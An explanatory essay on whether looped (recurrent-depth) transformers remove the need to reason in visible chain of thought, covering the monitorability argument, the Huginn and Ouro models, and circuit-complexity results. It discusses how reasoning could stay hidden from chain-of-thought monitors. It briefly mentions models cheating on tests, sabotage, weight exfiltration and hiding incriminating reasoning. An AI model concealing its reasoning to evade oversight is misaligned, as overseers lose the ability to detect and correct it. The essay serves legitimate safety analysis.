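# Whether recurrent depth removes the need for transformers to reason in written tokens

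## Why a transformer is said to need written reasoning, and what looping changes

A language model with recurrent depth, or looping, runs the same block of layers several times on each token before predicting the next one. Most language models are instead transformers of fixed depth, which send each token through their layers once. If a problem has more dependent steps than those layers can carry out, the model has to do part of the work in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer.

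Researchers who oversee AI systems read the chain of thought for signs of trouble. Some of their confidence in it rests on the claim that a transformer must write down some of its reasoning on hard enough problems. An ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes a token. A looped model can do more, but whether it can do enough to make written reasoning unnecessary depends on the model and the task.

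### How information moves through a transformer

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through its layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one. This completes one forward pass, and the model adds the new token to the end of the text before starting the next.

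Recomputing the whole text for each new token would waste a lot of work, so models store some of the results in a key-value (KV) cache. In every layer, attention computes a "key" and a "value" for each token. The model compares a later token with the stored keys to score how much each earlier token matters, then blends in the matching values. Keys and values are safe to store because they never change once computed, as Real Python's *key-value cache (KV cache)* explains. Each layer keeps its own keys and values, as in the basic implementation that the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes, so layer 20 can use what it stored for earlier tokens but not what layer 40 stored.

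Suppose a model has 60 layers and computes an intermediate result in layer 50 at the tenth token. Layer 51 can use that result at the tenth token and, through the cache, at every later token. Layers 1 to 50 can't use it at any token, because their attention draws only on what lower layers produced. Work that builds on the result therefore has only ten layers left at the eleventh token. If layer 51 takes the next step there, the twelfth token can continue from that step in layer 52 at the earliest. Because information never moves down to a lower layer, a chain of dependent operations inside the network can be at most 60 layers long, however many tokens it spans. Adding filler tokens, such as a row of dots, would let the model do more work in parallel but wouldn't allow a longer chain.

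At the top of its stack of layers, a transformer picks a visible token, which enters at layer 1 in the next pass. This is the only path from an upper layer to a lower layer at a later position, as Korbak shows with a diagram in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits, while the model discussed below, which has that vocabulary, holds 5,280 numbers internally for each token. A long calculation therefore has to be written out in many small pieces.

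Engineers noticed this restriction well before anyone thought of it as a safety feature. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) treated it as a defect, because a layer cannot access the higher-level representations that the model has already computed for earlier tokens. The paper proposed an architecture that makes all past representations available to all later ones.

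### The argument that hard tasks force a model to write

The safety reading comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. They do not number their premises, but the argument comes apart fairly cleanly:

1. Some tasks take a long chain of serial steps, meaning operations that cannot start before the previous result is known. A system that does such a task needs a working memory for the results in between.
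2. A single forward pass of a transformer has room for only a limited number of serial steps.
3. Information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a token that the model has written.
4. Pretraining on human text leaves a model with a strong habit of using words roughly as people use them.

The conclusion is that when a task is hard enough, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there.

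Korbak and colleagues call this conclusion the externalized reasoning property. They say it is useful for safety because the most harmful things an AI system might do, such as sabotage or copying its own weights out of a company's control, probably take a good deal of planning. If so, the plan has to appear somewhere in the text. They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they expect some dangerous actions to need very little, particularly once people routinely give AI systems high-stakes work.

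These premises need different kinds of support. The claim that some tasks resist being done in parallel rests on conjectures in complexity theory that most specialists accept. The limit on a single pass and the lack of a path from later layers back to earlier ones are facts about the architecture, which anyone with the model's design can check. The habit of using words in their ordinary sense is an observation about current models, and Korbak and colleagues say that it might be eroded by heavy reinforcement learning, which here rewards right answers whatever the reasoning looks like. The argument also depends on the word "sufficiently". It establishes that a threshold exists, but without a figure for how many steps fit into one pass, we can't use it to tell which side of the threshold a particular task falls on.

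### Having to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. Models often write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it. In his talk, Korbak describes the necessity claim as the more theoretical and the propensity claim as the more empirical. He reports that models are often unable to keep a piece of information out of their chain of thought even when instructed to.

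The difference between necessity and tendency matters because they would fail in different ways. A tendency to reason in writing can disappear without any change to the architecture, and a training penalty on long reasoning or the model's awareness that someone is reading might be enough to remove it. Neither would remove a necessity, which ends only if the model can do the whole task inside a forward pass. The successes of monitoring so far don't show which of the two was responsible. A model that writes "Let's hack" before it cheats on a test may have needed to write down its plan or may simply have had the habit, and Korbak and colleagues say that the proportion of each is unclear.

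Even where a model needs to write out its reasoning, its text may not be complete or faithful. The argument establishes that some of the reasoning the model relies on is in the text. Other relevant reasoning may stay in the activations, the numbers inside the network, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought on a hard task could include only the harmless-looking part while the incriminating part stays hidden. A model could conceivably also use ordinary words with private meanings. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes separate measures for legibility, roughly whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, roughly whether the text contains what the reader would need. A model could need its notes to solve a problem and still score badly on either measure.

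### Two models that loop

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built and released Huginn-3.5B, the first recurrent-depth language model near its scale, and described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They thought it wasteful that a model must reduce extensive internal work to a single word before it can continue, the same bottleneck that Korbak and colleagues value. They wanted a model that could reason for longer in its activations ("latent reasoning").

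Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two entry layers turn the text into an internal representation, *e*. A block of four layers then runs over and over on a working state, *s*, and two exit layers turn the final state into a prediction. The state starts as random noise. At each iteration the block receives the previous state together with *e* and returns a new state:

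sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

where R is the four-layer block and r is the loop count. So the prompt comes in again at every iteration, which makes Huginn a re-read loop. Geiping and colleagues explain this choice by comparison with gradient descent, a method that improves a guess by small corrections: each correction has to consult the data, and a procedure that consulted the data only at the start would not settle on an answer that depends on them in the right way.

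During training, they drew the loop count at random for each batch, with a mean of 32 and occasional much higher values, so that the model would work at many depths. They trained it on about 800 billion tokens, a small amount by industrial standards, with a heavy emphasis on code and mathematics. They warn that they had enough compute for only one large run, on a largely untested data mixture.

Ouro came later in the same year and is much closer to commercial practice. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from a group at ByteDance and several universities, describes two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and long documents. Ouro has no separate entry and exit layers. The whole stack, 24 layers in the smaller model and 48 in the larger, runs four times. The embedded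 text enters once, at the bottom of the first iteration, and each later iteration receives only the output of the one before it. Ouro is therefore a carry loop, in which only the state carries information about the prompt into later iterations.

Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight iterations, saw spikes in the training loss, and cut the number to four after the first three trillion tokens. They also gave the model an exit gate, a small component that estimates after each iteration whether to stop, so that easy tokens can get fewer than four.

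| | Huginn-3.5B | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct layers | 8 (2 entry, 4 looped, 2 exit) | 24, all looped | 48, all looped |
| Loop count | 32 on average in training | 4 | 4 |
| Effective depth | 132 at 32 iterations | 96 | 192 |
| Training tokens | about 0.8 trillion | 7.7 trillion | 7.7 trillion |
| How the prompt enters | again at every iteration | once, at the start | once, at the start |

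Effective depth is the number of layers a model runs in succession in one forward pass, counting repeats. *LoopCD* (2026) gives the general formula. A model with p entry layers, k looped layers, d iterations and l exit layers stores p + k + l layers but has an effective depth of p + kd + l. Huginn, with 32 iterations, stores 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers and has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

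Models are often looped to save memory, since the repeated layers need to be stored only once. This reason has little to do with whether a model's reasoning is visible. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model with 37% as many parameters came close to an ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension when both used the same computation per answer.

### Which part of the argument looping touches

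The premise that looping changes is the limit on a single forward pass. It raises the limit, in Huginn's case from 8 layers to 132. In the standard form of these models it leaves the other architectural premise alone. Each iteration has its own compartment in the KV cache, so the unrolled network behaves like a tall ordinary transformer in which information still moves up or sideways, and a late iteration can reach an early one at the next token only through the written text. (Both teams also tried sharing the cache between iterations to save memory. Sharing can let an early iteration read what a late one stored, and that is a way down without any text.)

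Korbak and colleagues list Huginn as a threat to monitoring alongside a rather different design, the continuous chain of thought, in which the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. The hidden chain in that design can go on for as long as the text would have, whereas looping with a fixed count multiplies the length of the hidden chain by a fixed number. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) set out to measure the longest computation a model can do without a readable step. They expect recurrence to weaken the case that thinking out loud is necessary. They seem right about the direction, but the size of the effect depends on how much looping lengthens the hidden chain.

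A looped model may run its layers only a few times. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from 2026, runs 22 layers twice, and its developers report in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) that two passes gave the best trade-off in their experiments. Raschka points out that this is in effect a 44-layer model, and that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. He adds that making a model bigger would also let it do more per token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, are more worried about looping than he is, partly because of press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may use it. They agree that a 60-layer stack run twice has about the depth of an ordinary 120-layer model, but they worry that the same design could also go much deeper. Judging a looped model's depth therefore requires both its layer count and its loop count.

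Whether a looped model writes out its reasoning depends largely on how its developers train it. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro on about 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code, to make its "Thinking" versions, which write out long reasoning much as non-looped models do. Three quantities determine whether a looped model has to write on a particular task.

A task requires the same number of serial steps whatever model performs it, while the architecture determines how much serial depth is available between one token and the next. The smaller Ouro has 96 layers of serial depth per token, but a single reasoning step may use several layers. Increasing the loop count after training does not reliably add usable depth. The smaller Ouro's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 41% with one loop to 67% with four, then fell to 64% with eight.

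The last quantity is the serial depth that the trained model actually uses, which can be far less than the depth available. In an extreme case, one of Geiping and colleagues' failed training runs, the network learned early on to ignore the state from the previous iteration and predicted text equally well with 1 iteration and with 32. It was nominally 132 layers deep but effectively had only eight. The successful Huginn does benefit from its iterations, but *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence that it works through arithmetic step by step inside the loop.

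To solve a task that requires more steps than its available depth allows, a looped model must reason in written tokens, as an ordinary transformer must, unless it finds a shortcut. If the depth in use is already enough for the task, the model does not need a chain of thought, though it may still write one because it learned to in training. In between are tasks that the architecture could solve without written reasoning but the trained model cannot. For these, the model needs to write only until it is trained to use more of its loop.

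## Deciding whether a task needs many serial steps

The usual way of doing a task can take far more serial steps than the task requires. Long division on paper takes a thousand steps to produce a thousand-digit answer, because each digit depends on the remainder left by the one before it. But a machine with enough parts working in parallel can divide numbers of any length in a small, fixed number of rounds. The premise that some tasks need a long chain of serial steps refers only to the steps that remain when as much of the work as possible is done in parallel.

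Computer scientists count those steps with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which turns its inputs into one output, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the final output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would be the running time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose circuit depth as their measure partly because it depends on the task and not on a particular program for it. The depth of the shallowest circuit for a task is the least serial work that any method needs. The number of gates must be limited, though, because a big enough circuit could store the answer to every possible input and look it up. Theorists therefore require polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

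### Two tasks that look equally serial

A permutation of five objects in a row is an instruction for rearranging them. The task is to work out the combined effect of n permutations applied one after another. The obvious method combines the first two, then combines the result with the third, and so on, which takes n − 1 rounds.

A balanced tree is much faster. Combining two permutations is a small lookup: for each object, see where the first permutation sends it, and then where the second sends it from there. The result is again a permutation of five objects. The order of the permutations matters, but the grouping does not, so with eight permutations p₁ to p₈ the work can go like this:

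1. Combine p₁ with p₂, p₃ with p₄, p₅ with p₆ and p₇ with p₈, all at the same time.
2. Combine the result for p₁ and p₂ with the result for p₃ and p₄, and do the same for the other four.
3. Combine the two halves.

This takes three rounds instead of seven. In general, the tree needs about log₂ n rounds for n permutations, so 1,024 permutations take 10 rounds instead of 1,023. The tree works because we can summarise the second half of the list before we know the result of the first half. The summary never gets bigger, because the combined effect of any stretch, however long, is one of 120 permutations.

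A different task is to find the output of a circuit's last gate, given a description of the circuit and its inputs. This also looks like a list of small steps, each using earlier results. But to summarise the second half of the gates in advance, we would need its outcome for every combination of values that the first half might pass to it. If 100 wires cross the middle, that table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows. Nobody knows a way around this for circuits in general, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that circuit evaluation is complete for P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A drastic parallel shortcut for circuit evaluation would therefore give one for every problem in P.

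| Task | Rounds when done in order | Rounds with the best known parallel method |
|---|---|---|
| Adding n numbers modulo 7 | n − 1 | a fixed number, with gates that can count |
| Composing n permutations of five objects | n − 1 | about log₂ n |
| Finding whether one-way links connect two of n points | up to n − 1 | about log₂ n, by finding all routes of up to 2 links, then 4, then 8 |
| Evaluating a circuit of n gates | up to n | no general shortcut known |

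To judge whether a new task needs many serial steps, it helps to ask whether someone could process the middle without having seen the beginning, and whether the information they would have to pass on stays small.

### Where a fixed-depth transformer stands

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by how the necessary depth grows with n. The circuits below all have polynomial size.

- AC0: fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that can each read any number of inputs.
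- TC0: the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting possible.
- NC1: depth proportional to log n, with gates that read at most two inputs.
- NC: depth at most some fixed power of log n. These are the problems with fast parallel algorithms.
- P: everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, however serial the method.

Each class contains the ones before it, but mathematicians mostly don't know which of them differ. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), they have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, because no AC0 circuit can compute a majority. They have not even ruled out that TC0 equals P, although hardly anyone believes it does.

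A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps is limited to AC0 if it uses a fixed number of bits for each internal number, and to TC0 if its precision can grow in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. Most of the literature assumes log n precision because that is just enough to store a position in the text or take an even average over all of it. Real models have fixed precision, which can restrict what they compute. Li and colleagues give the example of Llama 2's 16-bit format, which has no number between 256 and 258, so the model cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens. At the input lengths in their experiments, however, they found that 16 bits behaved more like log n precision.

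The proof of these limits replaces each transformer layer with a small circuit of fixed depth and stacks the circuits. A longer input makes the stack wider but not deeper.

David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if a fixed-depth threshold circuit could do the permutation task, every problem in NC1 would also be in TC0. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ. If they do, no fixed-depth transformer can do the task at every length in a single forward pass. Depth that grows with log n would be enough, and a loop could in principle supply it. Logarithmic depth would not be enough for circuit evaluation unless every problem in P has a fast parallel algorithm.

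### What written steps add

Li and colleagues prove that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T tokens before answering can simulate any circuit with T gates. In their construction, each token records the value of one gate. The model uses the token's position to identify the next gate and where its inputs come from. Attention retrieves those inputs from the text, the feed-forward step computes the gate, and the model writes the result, so computation of the next gate can start again from the first layer. With polynomially many tokens, the model can solve every problem in P. However, it needs different weights for each input length, and the proof doesn't show that training would find them.

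Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work with a single model for all input lengths and simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at one machine step per written token. Their construction assumes idealised attention and a slightly unusual form of normalisation. How much the model gains depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input:

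- About log n tokens add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal show that such a model stays within L, the problems solvable with a tiny working memory that grows with log n, and they could not name a single concrete problem where so short a chain would help.
- About n tokens are enough for anything a finite-state machine can do, including composing permutations. There is still an upper limit, since an ordinary computer can reproduce the whole process in roughly n² steps.
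- Polynomially many tokens give exactly P.

Li and colleagues tighten the result for short chains. If the model writes log₂ n yes-or-no tokens, there are only n possible chains. A wide circuit can try them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. This takes only constant depth, so a model with a chain this short remains in TC0.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that, for any reasonable budget of at least n written steps, raising the budget to a slightly higher power lets transformers solve strictly more problems. For instance, they can solve some problems with n^1.01 steps that they can't solve with n. The proof builds on a classical theorem about running time and doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but its method doesn't work for budgets smaller than n.

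### The experiments on small models

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch, varying the number of layers and the length of the input. Some models had to answer immediately, and others first wrote out the running results. A third set, the control, received the running results as extra training targets but could not read them back. Without this control, the extra information in the training data could have explained the benefit of writing out the results.

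On permutations of five objects, the models without a chain of thought mostly scored around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only the models that wrote out the partial results did well. In repeated squaring, the model squares a number again and again, keeping the remainder modulo p. Even a one-layer model could solve this task perfectly with written steps. Models with written steps also did better on circuit evaluation, and the gap was largest for shallow models. But for addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow models needed only the extra training targets to succeed at moderate lengths.

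The squaring result is weaker evidence than it looks. Cryptographers conjecture that repeated squaring has no parallel shortcut under certain conditions, for instance when p is the product of two large primes. Li and colleagues used a single prime below 1,000 and acknowledge that their set-up does not quite meet the conditions. A prime modulus allows a shortcut. Squaring a number n times raises it to the power 2ⁿ, and Fermat's little theorem lets us replace that exponent with its remainder modulo p − 1. Finding the remainder and then the power takes a number of multiplications that grows only with log n and log p. So the models without a chain of thought were struggling with a task that, in this form, isn't inherently serial.

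### When a chain can be erased or shortened

The theorems so far concern what some transformer could do with hand-picked weights. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what a transformer already trained by any method can still do without the content of its chain of thought. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy any fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on a given mix of inputs. A task is "inherently serial" if no such circuit gets every input right, "average-case serial" if the ceiling stays clearly below 100%, and "maximally serial" if the ceiling is no better than guessing.

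How accurately a shallow circuit can compose permutations of five objects depends on the inputs. Suppose each permutation is drawn at random from the 60 even ones, which amount to an even number of swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a shallow circuit can do no better than guess, and it will be right one time in 60. If the draws are from all 120 permutations, the circuit can count the odd ones to learn whether the result is odd or even, which raises its accuracy from one in 120 to one in 60. If nearly all the input sequences contain at most three permutations that move anything, the circuit can pick those out and combine them. Its accuracy can then be close to 100%, although the general task still needs as many serial steps.

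As He and colleagues prove, replacing a model's chain of thought with anything that ignores its content, such as filler or a restatement of the question, limits accuracy to the ceiling for a single forward pass, because the model then makes only one pass over the question and some padding. In their tests, four-layer models that wrote out running products of even permutations were always right at lengths up to 128. With the chain erased, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, against 1.7% for guessing. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer did not change this.

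How much a chain can be shortened depends on how much of it a shallow circuit could have produced. If a shallow circuit can imitate the model's chains with a difference in only 10% of cases, the model's accuracy can be at most 10 percentage points above the ceiling for shallow circuits. Text that follows easily from the rest of the chain, such as a restatement or a routine check, does not add to this difference, and a developer can cut it without loss but has to keep the steps that build on one another.

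The length of a written chain is still a poor guide to how many serial steps a task requires. A tree composes n permutations in log₂ n rounds, but a model writing it out would need n/2 results for the first round, n/4 for the second, and so on, for a total of n − 1, as many as composing the permutations one at a time. He et al. conjecture that, for even permutations, no transformer can become reliably accurate with fewer than roughly n/log n written tokens. If a chain is long only because each token holds little information, a looped model might replace it with a few iterations, since a hidden state holds far more than a token.

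### How far the argument reaches

Some of these results don't depend on unproved assumptions. A transformer with fixed depth and fixed precision cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones, because AC0 circuits provably can't. But at the higher precision, the claims about permutations assume that TC0 and NC1 are different, and the claims about circuit evaluation also assume separations between complexity classes that haven't been proved.

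A bigger difficulty in practice is that the theorems describe what happens as the input grows without limit. He and colleagues note that at any fixed length, a large enough circuit is a lookup table, so we can't use such a theorem to predict that a particular model will fail at 500 items. For permutations, a model might fail only on extremely long inputs. If a 60-layer model learned the tree and used two layers for each round, it could compose 2³⁰ permutations, about a billion, in one forward pass, far more than would fit in its context window.

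Trained models fall well short of this, but they get further with more layers. He and colleagues trained models to track the running product of even permutations without writing anything, with the correct product as a training target at every position. Two layers could follow about 8 permutations, four layers about 30, and eight layers about 110. Each doubling of depth nearly quadrupled the number of permutations a model could follow, so assuming one step per layer underestimates what a deep model can do.

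Some failures without a chain of thought have little to do with depth. In one of the control tasks, a shallow circuit can compute the exact answer, yet four-layer models without a chain were right only a quarter of the time because training did not produce the full method. He and colleagues also trained models to write only every second or every fourth running product, and those models did no better than chance. But four-layer models that could follow 30 permutations without writing intermediate products should have been able to multiply two per written token, so this failure looks more like a limit of training than of the architecture.

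The same doubt applies to the larger models that He and colleagues tested. They described the even-permutation task in words, as rotations of an object, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest named the right final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations if it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, no model got above 3% at any length, but the models did just as badly on two control tasks with a ceiling of 100%. He and colleagues say that all their results match the theorems, which is true in the sense that no model beat its ceiling. But we can learn very little about serial depth from these results, because the models failed even at four rotations, which involve only three compositions, and did equally badly on the easy controls.

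Theorems about the worst case can also make ordinary work look harder than it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions when their results are partly random. Theorists believe that no low-depth circuit solves every such problem, which would suggest that a model cannot do a lot of planning in one pass. This is probably the most relevant example for the safety argument, because sabotage takes planning. But a plan with few branches, or one that resembles thousands in the training data, could be much easier to find, just as composing permutations is easy when most of them leave everything in place.

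For most everyday tasks, nobody knows the limit on what a transformer can solve without written reasoning. When He and colleagues replaced the chains of thought of four open models with filler on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, but the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems. A single pass through dozens of layers includes a fair amount of serial computation, so He and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the remaining accuracy as what a model solves "without any serial computation". The drop also doesn't measure how serial the problems are, because models that have learned to answer after a chain may do worse without one than their depth would force them to.

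The complexity classes are also too coarse to compare one looped model with another. He and colleagues point out that running a block of layers any fixed number of times leaves a model with the same kind of limit as before. The classes therefore don't distinguish Huginn with 32 iterations from Huginn with one. But on an input of a few hundred items, the extra iterations could well determine whether the model has to write out its reasoning.

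## Working out how many loops could replace the written steps

Raising Huginn's loop count from 32 to 320 would increase its effective depth from 132 layers to 1,284, but the depth would still be fixed. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) treats any model with a fixed loop count as a special case of the ordinary transformer, so any problem it can solve at every input length in one forward pass is in TC0. More loops would only let the model handle longer inputs before it runs out of layers.

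The class of solvable problems changes only if the loop count grows with the length of the input. Ouro doesn't work like this, because its exit gate can stop before the fourth loop but can't add a fifth. Someone running Huginn could raise its loop count by hand for longer inputs. How much this would help depends on how fast the count grows.

### What a logarithmic number of loops can do

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. Checking whether a list of moves returns a small puzzle to its starting position and composing permutations of five objects are both tasks of this kind. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for any regular language there is a looped transformer that recognises it at every input length. The transformer has eight repeated layers and nine final ones, and it needs about log₂ n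 iterations for n symbols.

The proof implements the permutation example's balanced tree inside the model. Each symbol changes the machine's state in a fixed way, so any stretch of symbols can be represented by a small table that maps each starting state to the resulting state. At the start, every token is active and holds the table for its own symbol. In each iteration, every second active token fetches the table of the active token before it, combines the two tables by lookup and stays active, while the earlier token drops out. After k iterations, each active token covers a stretch of 2ᵏ symbols. The last token of the input collects any pieces left over when n is not a power of two.

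Sharing weights makes this harder. In an ordinary transformer, a particular layer can be trained or designed to merge stretches of 32 symbols. A looped block has the same weights at every iteration, so it has to compute which tokens are still active. In the proof, each token counts the active tokens up to its own position and checks whether the count is even. The block also has to erase old values before they interfere with the next round. These extra steps are why the looped block needs eight layers per doubling of the input, while a version with different weights at each level needs four.

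Some tasks need fewer loops. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a single layer looped about log₂ n times can compose n elements of any finite group, which is a set of reversible operations such as permutations. The layer's feed-forward step contains a lookup entry for every pair of operations, so the 120 permutations of five objects require 14,400 entries.

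Graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether one-way links lead from one point to another, also needs only about log₂ n loops, because each loop can double the length of the routes found so far. Merrill and Sabharwal's model stores a yes-or-no entry for every pair of points and, in each loop, checks every possible midpoint between them at once.

For 100 points, the model needs seven iterations and 32 layers in total. Looping supplies this depth, but the method also needs space for its parallel work. For n points, it uses n³ blank padding tokens to hold the results for every combination of two endpoints and a midpoint. With 100 points, that is a million padding tokens, on top of 10,000 tokens describing the links.

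A transformer that writes a chain of thought of about log n tokens stays inside TC0, but looping it about log n times takes it beyond TC0 if the usual conjectures hold.

We can also use the theorems to calculate how long an input a fixed depth can handle. An ordinary transformer needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for a regular language, where the brackets mean rounding up. So 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols, and 80 layers for about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) A looped model with the theorem's layout would handle 32,768 symbols in 15 iterations, with an effective depth of 129 layers, slightly less than Huginn's.

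### How depth and length were related in training

Merrill and Sabharwal then trained transformers of different depths to track the running product of even permutations. They used 100 million sequences and recorded the longest length at which the best model of each size was at least 95% accurate. Between 6 and 24 layers, that length doubled with about every 4.8 extra layers. Their fitted line gives about 23 permutations for 6 layers and a little over 300 for 24. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven permutations.

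The fit is good, but the range of depths is too narrow to extrapolate far. On the same task, He and colleagues' models could follow roughly 14 times as many permutations with four times the depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's line gives a 13-fold gain for the same fourfold increase, from 6 layers to 24. Over such a range, exponential growth looks much like growth with the square of the depth. But at 132 layers, the exponential line gives nearly two billion permutations, while a square law starting from He and colleagues' eight-layer result gives about 30,000.

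None of the models in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment was looped, so the results concern depth in general. The tree may be harder to learn for a block with shared weights. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) reports that loops after the third hardly increased the number of lines of a short program that the smaller Ouro could follow.

### Faster-growing loop counts

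For each whole number d, the class TCᵈ allows the same kinds of gate as TC0 but a depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ. Together these classes make up NC. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that transformers looped about (log n)ᵈ times can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ if they can also add blank tokens, up to any fixed power of n. The loops provide the circuit's depth and the blank tokens provide its width.

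Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, find the same match between loops and circuit depth, but they get the width by letting the model's internal vectors grow with the input, and they allow a different model for each input length. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), a looped model with a fixed number of bits per internal number reaches only ACᵈ, which has the same circuit depth but no majority gates.

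The table ignores constant factors and assumes enough padding and precision.

| How the loop count grows | Loops for 1,024 items | What the model can solve at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 32 | 32 | Only problems in TC0 |
| log₂ n | 10 | TC1, which includes regular languages and graph connectivity |
| (log₂ n)² | 100 | TC2 |
| In proportion to n | 1,024 | At least what n written steps can solve |

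A fixed cap of 32 iterations is more than log₂ n for any input shorter than about four billion items. For a task that needs one iteration per doubling of the input length, the cap would never matter in practice, even though the model remains in the weakest class in the table. If a task needs (log₂ n)² iterations, 32 are too few once the input has more than about 50 items.

Unless NC equals P, the hardest problems in P need a loop count that grows faster than any fixed power of log n, so no loop count in the first three rows is enough. Two of these problems are circuit evaluation and Horn satisfiability, which asks whether a set of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" contains a contradiction. The obvious method for Horn satisfiability applies the rules one after another. Each conclusion may trigger the next rule, and nobody knows how to shorten such chains in general.

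Xu and Sato also prove that a chain of (log n)ᵏ tokens gives a transformer no more power than about (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ loops. They cut the chain into stretches of log n tokens and show that a shallow circuit can compute each one. For an input of 1,000 items, one loop of a wide enough model could then replace about ten tokens, again ignoring constants. This rate applies only to chains that are very short compared with the input.

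### Copying a chain of thought one loop at a time

For longer chains, Saunshi and colleagues prove a simpler result, that m loops can replace m written tokens. For any transformer with L layers that writes m tokens before answering, they construct a looped transformer that gives the same answer after m iterations. The looped block has L layers plus a small fixed number, and its input is the prompt followed by m blank tokens. Each iteration fills in the next blank with a hidden version of the token the original model would have written.

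The theorem assumes that the prompt length and the number of steps are known in advance. The looped model also needs slightly larger internal vectors and a few more attention heads than the original. As with the other theorems, the weights are chosen by hand.

Copying the chain this way hides the steps but does not reduce the serial work, because each loop runs a block at least as deep as the whole original model. It can also require more total computation, since a looped model in this form recalculates every position at each iteration, while a model that writes its steps can reuse its KV cache and calculate only the new token.

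The blank tokens matter because they provide memory. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) studies loops that carry only a small state between iterations and can otherwise only reread the prompt. An ordinary computer could imitate such a loop by storing the state and a counter, however many iterations it ran, so extra iterations give the loop more time but no more memory. If the state grows no faster than some power of log n, the loop can't solve the hardest problems in P, assuming those problems need more memory than such a state provides. A chain of thought can solve them because every token adds to what the model can look back at.

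Huginn and Ouro carry a state at every position, so Zhang's limit doesn't apply to them. A chain of 10,000 tokens at 16 bits each contains 160,000 bits. Huginn stores 5,280 numbers at each position, so if each number uses 16 bits, two positions can hold more than the whole chain. A trained model can't use all of this capacity, but it will likely run out of serial depth well before it runs out of storage.

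Saunshi and colleagues' theorem covers only models that always pick the most likely token. Models often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and Xu and Sato's *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) shows that this can give written steps an advantage. A model that samples its steps can estimate how many solutions a set of constraints has in cases where a deterministic loop can't. The paper explicitly compares sampled steps with deterministic loops, so it doesn't rule out that a loop with its own source of randomness could do the same, and Huginn's state starts as random noise.

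### Writing down only every L-th state

A model could also do part of a chain in its loops and write down the rest. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, October 2026) gives a construction for this. It starts from an existing proof in which a transformer imitates a Turing machine by writing one token for each step of an intermediate machine. That machine keeps its data in queues, and at every step it reads the symbol at the front of each queue and adds a new one at the back.

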